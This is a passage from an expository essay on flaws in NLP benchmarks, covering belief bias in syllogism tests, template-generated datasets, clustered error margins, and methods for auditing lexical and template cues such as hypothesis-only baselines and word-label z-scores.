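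More recent evidence on belief comes mostly from syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, including some with a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. In one, the premises are that everything with an engine needs oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion is that cars have engines. On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for weaker ones.

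That suggests the belief cue fades as models improve, although the measure has a flaw. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words such as "blargs", and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. A model that tended to reject any argument containing nonsense words would appear to have a belief bias, even though it had no beliefs about the conclusions.

Reasoning in steps doesn't reliably remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote out a seemingly logical argument and still ended at the plausible answer instead of the valid one. They had at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) for the argument and the answer together, far less than a current reasoning model can use. Longer reasoning may help. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it, and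 finds a bias toward the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5.1 was among the affected models. Extended thinking suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B.

A 2026 competition built the problem into its scoring. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the organizers balanced 960 syllogisms by validity and believability, and computed

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

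where CE, the content effect, measures how far believability influences the answers. A model with no content effect keeps its full accuracy as its score, while a content effect of 1 already cuts the score by 41%. None of these tests varies how common the swapped words are, so they offer no evidence on whether reasoning models still favor the more frequent verb.

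## Templates: many items, little variety

Even without help from word frequency or remembered facts, a model can still answer correctly from the sentence frame alone, without making the inference, as in the toy items where "some" always meant neutral. Repeated frames also make a benchmark look more precise than it is, because a thousand items built from ten frames provide much less evidence than a thousand different sentences would.

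### How a few frames become thousands of items

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates* (MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues, 2024) includes the template "I started taking {drug} before I experienced {ade}", where "ade" stands for an adverse drug effect such as nausea. With 40 drugs and 50 effects, this template gives 2,000 sentences. Adding an optional "recently" would double that to 4,000 but would test almost nothing new.

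García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) used this method in *This is not a Dataset* to build one of the largest tests of negation, with 381,300 sentences. The model judges whether each statement is true or false, without a separate premise. Many items still differ by a single swap. For example, "Bills may be part of birds" is true, and the program makes a false version by replacing "birds" with a randomly chosen distractor, "human bodies". Negated templates reverse the answers, so "Bills are never part of birds" is false.

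The word relations come mostly from WordNet, and the templates fall into 11 patterns:

| Relation | Word relations used | Templates | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy, word and definition | 2,996 | 21 | 281,624 |
| Hypernymy | 634 | 24 | 60,864 |
| Antonymy (two patterns) | 58 in each | 45 | 18,270 |
| The other seven patterns | 354 | 108 | 20,542 |

Each relation produces 93 sentences on average. "A flight is a scheduled trip by plane between designated airports" counts as one item, and the same sentence with "commonly" after "is" counts as another. The first pattern supplies 74% of the dataset, so a model's overall accuracy mostly reflects how well it handles 21 ways of matching a word to its definition.

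### Frames that fix the answer

In most of the patterns, the template alone doesn't determine the label. For example, "A week may be part of a month" is true and "A week may be part of a fence" is false. The antonym patterns are an exception. "Expenditure and income are synonyms" is false because the two words are opposites. Replacing "expenditure" with "wood" gives "Wood and income are synonyms", which is also false because the words are unrelated.

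As a result, every sentence from a given antonym template has the same truth value. In García-Ferrero and colleagues' truth table, affirmative sentences in these patterns are always false and negated ones always true. A program that only checked for a negation would therefore label all 18,270 sentences correctly, without using the swapped pair. A template such as "X and Y are opposites" would have prevented this, since it is true of expenditure and income but false of wood and income.

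The antonym patterns make up less than 5% of the dataset, so this rule would add only about 2.4 points to the overall accuracy of a model that otherwise guessed. The rule matters much more when someone reports the antonym results separately as evidence that a model understands opposites.

### Fixed answers from untrained models

García-Ferrero and colleagues first tested models from 2023 or earlier, without any fine-tuning on the dataset. The second row shows the correct answer for most sentences of each type:

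| Model | Affirmative | Negated | Affirmative, with distractor | Negated, with distractor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Usual answer* | *true* | *false* | *false* | *true* | |
| LLaMA-65B | 96.3% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 99.3% | 50.3% |
| T5-xxl | 96.6% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 99.8% | 50.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 83.1% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 2.6% | 57.8% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 86.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 6.2% | 66.1% |

LLaMA-65B answered "true" to nearly everything. Its overall accuracy looks like guessing, but a tester who used only affirmative sentences without distractors would have reported 96.3% and credited it with excellent knowledge of word relations. T5-xxl, an unrelated model, has almost the same four scores, as we would expect if both models gave one fixed answer.

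Vicuna and Flan-T5, which had further training on dialogue or instructions, distinguished true affirmative sentences from false ones, but they usually answered "false" when a sentence contained a negation. On negated antonym sentences, which are true, Flan-T5 scored 25.6% in one pattern and 21.9% in the other. On the matching synonym sentences, which are false, it scored 98.0% and 98.5%. The link between frame and label in the antonym patterns didn't help these models because they hadn't been trained on the templates, and their tendency to label negated sentences false produced wrong answers on the negated antonym sentences.

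The same tendency affects the study's coherence measure. A model is coherent on a word pair if it gives opposite answers to the affirmative and negated sentences, whether or not those answers are correct. Flan-T5 was coherent on 46.4% of the pairs without distractors but only 1.2% of those with them. A model that answers "false" to every negated sentence is coherent whenever it answers "true" to the affirmative one. With a distractor, Flan-T5 also answers "false" to the affirmative sentence, so the two answers match. The 46.4% is therefore weak evidence that Flan-T5 understood negation.

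### Fine-tuning on the frames

After fine-tuning on 268,505 of the sentences, Vicuna scored 95.7% on the test portion and Flan-T5 94.1%. Two native English speakers checked a sample of 220 sentences and agreed with only about 90% of the labels. The models had therefore probably learned how the items were made, as with the 99% scores on the Glockner set.

García-Ferrero and colleagues kept all the sentences from one word relation on the same side of the split, so a model can't reuse the answer for a particular pair. But the same templates appear in the training and test data. To find out what Vicuna had learned, they fine-tuned it again on parts of the dataset. When trained only on affirmative sentences, it scored 95.7% on affirmative test sentences and 6% to 7% on negated ones. When trained only on negated sentences, it scored about 96% on negated sentences and 4.5% on affirmative ones. Scores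 this far below 50% mean that the model consistently gave the reverse of the right answer, as if the negation made no difference.

García-Ferrero and colleagues also trained Vicuna on each of the 11 patterns in turn and tested it on the others. Training on one pattern was never enough for it to handle all the rest, and training on the antonym patterns didn't help with the other nine, or vice versa. They conclude that the model relies on repeated structures and doesn't understand negation.

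That conclusion is reasonable for the dataset as a whole, but the antonym results are a poor test of it. The frame gives the right answer for every sentence in the antonym templates, so a model trained only on them doesn't need to learn anything else. A model trained on the hypernym pattern can fail on antonyms because it learns that affirmative sentences about related words are true. "Expenditure" and "income" are related, so the model will tend to accept "Expenditure and income are synonyms".

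### How many independent items there are

A model that misreads the phrase "in no context" will probably get most sentences with that phrase wrong, whichever nouns fill the slots. We learn little more from a hundred such errors than from the first few.

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Here, the *m* items from each template form a cluster. The intraclass correlation *r* measures how alike the results within a cluster are. At *r* = 0, knowing that the model got one item right doesn't help predict its results on the others from that template. At *r* = 1, the model gets either all the items from a template right or all of them wrong.

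If each item's score has variance σ², any two items from the same template have covariance *r*σ². There are *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of their total score is

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ².

Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With independent items it would be σ²/*m*. The extra factor is called the design effect, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to work out how many more students a study needs when it assigns whole seminar groups to a treatment. Dividing the number of items *n* by the same factor gives the effective sample size:

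effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If a benchmark has 1,000 items, 100 from each of 10 templates, and results on items from the same template have a moderate correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 1,000 items then give about as much information as 33 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error is nearly 14 points. The usual formula, which treats all the items as independent, gives 2.5 points.

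| Templates | Items per template | Effective number of items | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | ±13.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 270 | ±4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Longer word lists hardly help. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of templates divided by *r*, which is 33.3 in this example. Even a million more sentences from the same ten templates would not raise it past that limit. With so few templates, the 14-point figure is also slightly too low, and the standard small-sample correction raises it to about 16.

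The wider margin applies to claims about other templates of the same kind. Someone who only wants to know how a model handles these ten templates can ignore it. But people usually report a benchmark score as a measure of a skill, such as understanding antonyms, and that skill isn't limited to ten templates.

A wide margin of error doesn't inflate scores by itself, because luck can lower a score as easily as raise it. Reporting the best of many results does. If 20 models with a true accuracy of 80% took the ten-template test, and their luck was independent, the highest score would average about 93%. In practice, the models would often do poorly on the same frames, which would make the effect smaller.

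### Clustered errors in real benchmarks

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error whenever questions come in related groups. The standard error is the typical size of a score's random error, and about twice that gives the 95% margin. Miller's formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum covers all such ordered pairs. When a model tends to get related questions right together or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. When the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

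In real results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic questions, each in ten languages. The MGSM figures imply an *r* of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example above isn't extreme. Miller advises researchers to report the number of clusters next to the number of questions. The library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) can calculate suitable intervals by resampling whole clusters.

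For templates, *r* can be much higher. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school arithmetic questions into templates and fills in different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored the model on each set. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Differences between templates explained about three quarters of the variance in the model's success. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

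The simple formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.8 times as large with ten templates, but the measured ratio was 3.5. Qiu traced the gap to the comparison sets, which used a large share of the available templates and so varied unusually little. A version of the formula that accounts for this predicted the ratio almost exactly.

The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports dependence between the prompts of several widely used benchmarks. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by experts. They estimate that these questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. At an accuracy near the leading model's 74%, the margin of error is therefore about 7.5 points instead of 1. The top three models were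 within one point of each other, and statistical tests that accounted for the shared rules couldn't distinguish them.

Comparing two models is often more precise than these margins suggest. If both answer the same items, the tester can analyze the difference on each item, and the effect of a template that is hard for both largely cancels out. Miller also gives a clustered version of this calculation. So a gap of less than 14 points between two models may be reliable even if each score has a 14-point margin, provided the gap is consistent across templates.

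### From 18 sentence pairs to 770

Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, enlarged a small negation test in two ways, so templates can be compared with a less rigid method. The original test has 18 sentence pairs, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". The model fills in the last word, and the affirmative sentence counts as correct if the expected word is among the model's five most likely answers.

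The researchers made one extension by putting words from published category lists into the original template. They made the other by having GPT-3 write new pairs and then removing the bad ones by hand.

| | Original | Template extension | GPT-3 extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 18 | 770 | 750 |
| Distinct expected answers | – | 23 | 63 |
| BERT-base, affirmative accuracy | 100% | 58.4% | 55.3% |
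| Pairs where "not" changed BERT-base's top answer | 16.7% | 53.5% | 35.9% |
| Statistical power | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The small test gave a misleading picture of BERT-base. On the larger sets, the model missed more than 40% of the categories, after seeming perfect at naming them on the small test. Its top answer also changed much more often when the sentence contained "not", which had seemed to make almost no difference before.

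Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference, in this case between the two best models. It was almost zero for the original 18 pairs and barely higher for the template extension, which has 43 times as many items. The extension's 770 pairs share only 23 expected answers, so each answer appears about 33 times on average, compared with 12 times in the GPT-3 set.

That lack of variety may not be the main reason for the low power, because power also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Three models tied at 100% on the original set, so there was no difference to detect. On the template extension, the top two scored 65.9% and 65.1%, a gap that would be hard to confirm with any 770 items. The top two were further apart on the GPT-3 set, at 63.3% and 60.9%, so the power figures don't isolate the effect of using a template. The figures also come from a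 test that treats items as independent, so they may be too high for both extensions.

The new items were probably harder, which could also help explain BERT-base's fall from 100% to 58.4%. When people completed a sample of them with one word, they gave the expected answer 58.5% of the time on the template set and 45.5% on the GPT-3 set. "A carrot is a ___", for example, has several sensible endings, but only one is counted as correct. Bad luck in choosing the original 18 items is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because a model with a true accuracy of 58.4% would get 18 independent items right only about once in 16,000 attempts.

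These human scores can't be compared with BERT-base's, because people had one guess and the model had five. With one guess, the best model scored 39.7% on each set. The human check didn't include the original 18 pairs, so it is unclear how much of BERT-base's drop comes from harder or more ambiguous items.

Having a language model write the sentences didn't guarantee variety either. GPT-3 wrote 12,000 sentences to produce the final 1,500, and 62.5% of its output was duplicates.

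### The case for templates

Despite these problems, templates can provide control that ordinary text doesn't. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses this control in HANS, which tests whether a model accepts any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. HANS isn't a word-swap benchmark, because its hypotheses rearrange or shorten the premise, but it uses the same method, with 1,000 items from each of 30 templates.

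The makers chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in any combination. This rules out pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could label by noticing that the second sentence is absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in the grammatical forms the test uses, so unfamiliar verbs can't explain the errors. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because all the examples from a template have the same label.

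That last advantage is also the flaw in the antonym patterns of *This is not a Dataset*. It does little harm in HANS as long as models haven't trained on the templates. Half of the templates are entailments and half are not, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. Models trained on MultiNLI labeled almost all the entailments correctly and scored below 10% in most of the non-entailment cases. Very few independent items are enough to establish such a consistent failure.

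When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentences from the HANS templates to the training data, most models did very well on HANS, but they could have memorized which template goes with which label. To check, the researchers left some templates out of training and tested on those. BERT did well on some of them but scored 0% on entailments with a passive premise, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" followed by "The actor advised the lawyer". BERT had probably learned to label any passive premise as non-entailment, because its training data still contained many passive premises with that label.

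Templates can also supply sentences that are too rare to collect. MacPhail and colleagues searched 1,000 social media posts for four features that might confuse a model that detects drug side effects. Eight posts described the order of events, and each of the other three features, including negation, appeared once. At that rate, finding 100 natural examples of negation would mean reading about 100,000 posts. The researchers instead wrote 99 templates with 1,505 variations. Varying the wording this way reduces repetition.

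### EWoK

EWoK, a template-built benchmark in current use, avoids frames that reveal the answer. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* to test basic concepts such as left and right or help and hinder. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The matching targets place the piano on Ali's right after the left turn and on Ali's left after the right turn. The model should assign each target a higher probability after the context that fits it.

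Each target is therefore correct once and incorrect once, so its own probability can't reveal the answer. The frame's probability can't either, because every template includes both the fitting and the unfitting combinations. Some of the contrasts use antonyms. For example, an object moves toward the ground because someone dropped it and away from the ground because someone lifted it.

Surface features still affect the results. For the models Ivanova and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated strongly with sentence length, average word frequency and the score of a simple baseline that ignores word order. People's accuracy correlated with these features weakly or not at all.

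The dataset has 4,374 items from 880 templates, each filled in five ways. With five items per template and an *r* of 0.3, the dataset would be equivalent to about 2,000 independent items, far more than the 33 from ten templates. Scores for single domains are much less certain. Physical dynamics, the smallest of the 11 domains, has 75 items from about 15 templates. By the same calculation, these are equivalent to 34 independent items, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points at 80% accuracy. Ivanova and colleagues show how scores vary across the five sets of fillers, but every set uses the same templates, so this variation doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of templates.

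According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), EWoK is part of the official 2026 evaluation for the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on limited text. Models trained this way may be too weak for EWoK. The models in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) scored near chance on it, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats it as a supplementary measure partly because its results appear noisier than those of other tests.

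## How to test a benchmark for lexical and template cues

Researchers found most of the cues described so far one benchmark at a time, often years after that benchmark's first scores appeared. Anyone with a benchmark's items and labels can look for such cues with four tests. Reduced-input baselines and word counts come first because they need only a small classifier and some arithmetic.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it can't show |
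|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-input baselines | items with part of the text removed | accuracy of a classifier trained on the rest | whether other models use the same cue |
| Word-label statistics | hypotheses and their labels | words that lean toward one label | cues made of several words, or of rare ones |
| Held-out words and templates | a model to train, and new divisions of the data | the loss on unfamiliar words or frames | what a model learned before fine-tuning |
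| Variants scored in groups | several versions of each item | the share of groups with consistently right answers | shortcuts that work on every version |

### Reduced-input baselines

A reduced-input baseline is a classifier that sees only part of each item, in training as well as in testing. If it beats the majority-label baseline, that part contains information about the label. Three versions are useful for a word-swap benchmark. For the item "John shopped in IKEA" → "John went to IKEA", the classifier would see one of these:

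- hypothesis only: "John went to IKEA"
- swapped pair only: "shopped in" → "went to"
- template only: "John ___ IKEA"

The hypothesis-only and template-only classifiers should fail to predict the label, because neither sees both verbs. A high pair-only score is harder to judge. In plain affirmative sentences, the verb pair determines the label, so a high score is acceptable in a test of word knowledge. But it reveals a serious flaw if the benchmark's makers claim to test reasoning about whole sentences.

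Three groups published hypothesis-only results for SNLI between March and May 2018. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used the simplest method, a Naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together how often each word occurs with each label. It scored 63.3%, against 34.3% for the majority label. The classifier from Gururangan and colleagues, which reached 67.0% on SNLI, scored 53.9% on MultiNLI, where the majority label gets 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on ten datasets and beat the majority label on six. These are some of their results:

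| Dataset | How its makers got the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | crowd workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates about the participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | a program replaced a word | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| Add-one RTE | adding or removing an adjective | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | hand-written rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |

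The cues are strongest where people wrote the hypotheses to fit a label. But SPR shows that careless writing isn't the only reason a classifier can score well without the premise. SPR's hypotheses include the claims that experts were sentient and that a campaign was sentient. A classifier can label both correctly from world knowledge alone, because experts are sentient and campaigns aren't.

FN+ is closer to a word-swap benchmark, and its cue, bad grammar, is one that any automatic swap can introduce. To make non-entailments, a program substituted words that crowd workers had rejected as paraphrases, which produced some ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues examined 50 entailments and 50 non-entailments that their classifier had labeled correctly, and found that 88% of the entailments were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailments.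 The classifier beat the majority label by only 3.6 points overall, so an audit of swapped items should also check accuracy for each label.

Language models now write many test items, and these items also contain cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) applies the hypothesis-only test to three NLI datasets written by language models. It reports that classifiers trained on one model's items did much better on the other models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that different models leave similar cues. At least 80% of the hypotheses containing a capitalized "There" were entailments. The models may have copied this pattern from the examples in their prompts, much as SNLI's crowd workers seem to have copied words from their instructions. Testers should therefore train the hypothesis-only classifier on the new items, because one trained on SNLI would learn the cues left by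 crowd workers instead.

### What a low or a high baseline proves

SICK and Add-one RTE appear to pass the hypothesis-only test, but this is weaker evidence against cues than it seems. Tsuchiya also found no gain on SICK and suspected that its hand-written rules had prevented the bias. But SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, compared with about 549,000 in SNLI, and Tsuchiya's classifier labeled all but 8 of the 4,927 test items "neutral". It may have had too few examples to learn a weaker cue. SICK does have other cues. Lai and Hockenmaier showed in 2014 that negation, word overlap and hypernym relations predict its labels well, as Gururangan and colleagues note, and a hypothesis-only classifier can't measure overlap because it isn't given the premise.

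In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an extreme case by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two code words together determined the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Each code word occurred equally often with all three labels, so neither word revealed the label by itself, but a model given both sentences could score 100% from the code words alone.

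Word-swap benchmarks can have this structure naturally. Take four items with the frame "The street is ___":

- noisy → loud: entailment
- noisy → quiet: contradiction
- silent → quiet: entailment
- silent → loud: contradiction

"Loud" and "quiet" each appear in the hypothesis once with each label, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance. But the pair of swapped words still determines the label of all four items, so a designer who ran only the hypothesis-only test would wrongly conclude that the items require reading both sentences.

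Feng and colleagues also looked for such combinations in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. It thus solved 15% of the items the hypothesis-only version had failed. In one, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". People photographed looking at a camera are usually smiling, so the classifier could guess contradiction. Not all of the 15% comes from such guessing, though. In another item the noun was "train", which is real evidence because the premise was about a boy with a toy train and the hypothesis had a boy playing with toys.

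A high baseline score doesn't show that a model given the premise would ignore it, because the baseline classifier never sees the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model with the full input would use it. For the SNLI half of their 600 items, they chose hypotheses that a simple model could label, then edited the premise so that the label changed. For example, a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field contradicts "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The edited premise has the girl riding the ox in the Sahara, so it entails the same hypothesis. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get every edited item wrong.

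RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI items, got about 73% of the changed items right, so it was clearly using the premise. But it had scored 91% on the regular test set, and it scored only 42% on items changed from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often contain added details such as a reason or a purpose, and these may have led the model to keep answering "neutral". Srikanth and Rudinger accept that artifacts still cause some errors, but their paper's title makes a stronger claim than the 42% score supports.

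Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that how often models ignore part of the input varies by dataset. They paired each hypothesis with a premise from another item and counted how often the model changed its original prediction of "entailment" or "contradiction". Models fine-tuned on RTE did so 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 46.9% to 81.8% for MultiNLI. Hypothesis-only accuracy on MultiNLI reached 61.7%, so the lower rate there fits the suspicion that a strong cue leads models to ignore the premise. The reading comprehension results don't fit it. Partial-input baselines beat the majority label by 32 to 71 points, yet the full-input models changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

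Prompting didn't prevent the problem. GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MultiNLI answers when the prompt had no solved examples and 62.0% when it had three for each label. Its accuracy was higher with the examples, so they would have seemed only to help if accuracy had been the only measure.

Random premises make a poor test for word-swap items. They share few words with the hypothesis, so, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a model relying on word overlap would pass easily. A better edit changes only the premise's verb, as in the mismatch test, so that the premise "John phoned IKEA" is paired with the hypothesis "John went to IKEA". *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, follows the same principle. It moves one cue while leaving the actual error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

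The paper also gives a useful way to compare a model with a baseline:

model's correct answers − baseline's correct answers = gains − losses.

Gains are the items that only the model gets right, and losses are those that only the baseline gets right. A model that beats the baseline by ten items could have ten gains and no losses, or fifty gains and forty losses on easy items. The second result would need explaining because the model failed easy items that the baseline got right.

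### Word-label statistics

A baseline can show that the hypotheses contain a cue without showing what it is, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. Counting how often each word appears under each label can often identify the cue. Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP*, list 68 possible measures of bias, 28 of them about how words and phrases are distributed over the labels. For a word-swap benchmark, the first words to count are the replacement words.

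Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test of proportions. Suppose a word occurs in *n* hypotheses, and a share *p̂* of them have a certain label. If the word had no connection with the label, we would expect the base rate *p*₀, the label's share of the benchmark as a whole. The *z*-score measures how far apart the two are, in standard errors:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

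Suppose half of all items in a benchmark are entailments, and "went to" occurs in 40 hypotheses, 34 of which are entailments. *p̂* is 34/40 = 0.85, and the standard error is √(0.25/40) = 0.079. The *z*-score is (0.85 − 0.5)/0.079, or about 4.4. If the labels were independent of the verb, a count of 34 or more would occur about four times in a million.

That probability applies to one verb chosen in advance. Someone who tests every verb will find some high scores by luck, so Gardner and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words tested. With a level of 0.01 and 65 verbs, each verb needs a *z*-score of 3.6, and "went to" passes. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, which raises the threshold to close to 5, so a *z*-score of 4.4 would not be enough.

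Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of *p̂*/*p*₀. PMI does not account for *n*. A verb that occurs once, in an entailment, has a *p̂* of 1 and ranks above "went to", though its *z*-score is only 1. Researchers who use PMI therefore have to adjust the counts or set a minimum frequency. The *z*-score accounts for frequency, and it also detects common words that are only slightly associated with one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest *z*-scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment, though none of these words looks suspicious in a single item.

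Words that lean only slightly toward one label can still affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. The probability it gave entailment averaged 14.7 points higher for the 50 words with the highest entailment scores than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they concede, one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

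A cue with a high *z*-score can still be a weak predictor of the label. If 52.6% of the examples containing a word are labeled entailment, the word's *z*-score is 0.3 after 40 occurrences and 5.2 after 10,000, but in both cases guessing entailment from the word would be right only 52.6% of the time. It makes sense to report *p̂* and *n* next to the score.

In a small benchmark, the test can miss strong cues. A verb in ten hypotheses can't reach the 3.6 threshold even if all ten have the same label, because its *z*-score is then √10, or 3.2. Many word-swap benchmarks use each verb only a few times, so a list with no high *z*-scores is weak evidence that the benchmark has no verb cues. The designer can get larger counts by pooling verbs into groups chosen beforehand, for instance by how high they are in the WordNet hierarchy. The formula also assumes that items are independent. If the 40 hypotheses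 with "went to" came from a few near-identical templates and carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the *z*-score would fall from 4.4 to 2.2.

Gardner and colleagues regard every link between a single word and a label as spurious in a test of language understanding. This standard is strict for verb swaps, because a general verb such as "went to" will usually appear with the label "yes" even if every item is sound.

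### Held-out words and templates

Word counts show which cues are available. To find out how much a fine-tuned model depends on them, the auditor trains it several times on different parts of the data. A random split gives the ordinary score. A lexical split keeps every test verb out of training, and a template split keeps out every test template. A final split holds out both to test whether the model can handle a new verb in a new template.

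The lexical split is hard to make because items share verbs. If "sprinted to → went to" is in the training data, "drove to → went to" can't be in the test data. Dividing the verbs at random and discarding pairs with a verb from each group loses about half the items. The auditor should therefore also train the model on a random sample the same size as the lexical split's training set. The difference between this model's score and the lexical split score reflects unfamiliar verbs, while the rest of the drop comes from having less data. Without this control, the result is open to the objection that Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg raised about early work on lexical memorization.

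Template cues are easier to test for than lexical cues. With ten templates, the auditor trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each template has been held out once. The ten scores are worth reporting separately because an average can hide a failure on one template, such as BERT's failure on the passive sentences in HANS.

Neither split can show what a model learned in pretraining, and neither applies to a chat model that answers without solved examples. A fine-tuned model that does well on new verbs still needs the mismatch test, because it may have learned only to recognize verbs that sound general.

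### Variants scored in groups

Researchers can test any model, even one available only through a website, by changing details that don't affect the label. If a model's answers reflect the rule that shopping in a place entails going there, they should be the same for John in IKEA and for Maria in a bakery. An average over all the sentences can hide failures, because a new error on one item cancels out a new correct answer on another. A group score prevents this by giving credit only when the model correctly answers all the versions of an item, or a set share of them.

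In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) modified SNLI problems by replacing a noun, verb or adjective that occurred in both the premise and the hypothesis with the same new word in each. This does not change how the two sentences differ, so the inference stays the same. The method applies directly to word-swap benchmarks, because their premises and hypotheses share everything except the swapped pair.

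Zgreabăn and colleagues got the replacements from language models trained to fill in a missing word. They kept a suggestion only if it was the same part of speech as the original word, more probable than that word in both sentences, and not already in the item. They also required at least 20 variants for each original item, or seed, which left 2,222 seeds. They then tested 13 fine-tuned models on repeated draws of 20 variants per seed.

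The models' average accuracy on the variants was close to their accuracy on the seeds, ranging from 1.4 points lower to 0.2 points higher. But when a seed counted as correct only if the model got at least 90% of its variants right (18 out of 20), accuracy was 4.3 to 8.6 points lower than on the seeds. BERT-base, for example, scored 89.6% on the seeds, 88.9% on the variants and 84.7% under the 90% requirement.

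Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalize poorly, but the group scores are higher than independent errors would produce. If a model had an 89% chance of getting each variant right, independently of the others, it would reach 18 out of 20 for only about 62% of the seeds. The models did so for more than 80%, so they mostly got a seed's variants right together or wrong together. New words made them only slightly less reliable.

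Some of the loss may also come from faulty variants. In a final check of 100 variants, 91 were good. The 90% threshold allows for that error rate on average, but bad variants won't be spread evenly, so some seeds will have more than two bad ones. The annotators caught one replacement that had produced the contradictory sentence "The short player is tall." The seeds have faults too. For 31 seeds, no model got a single variant right, and only 29% of those seeds had a correct label.

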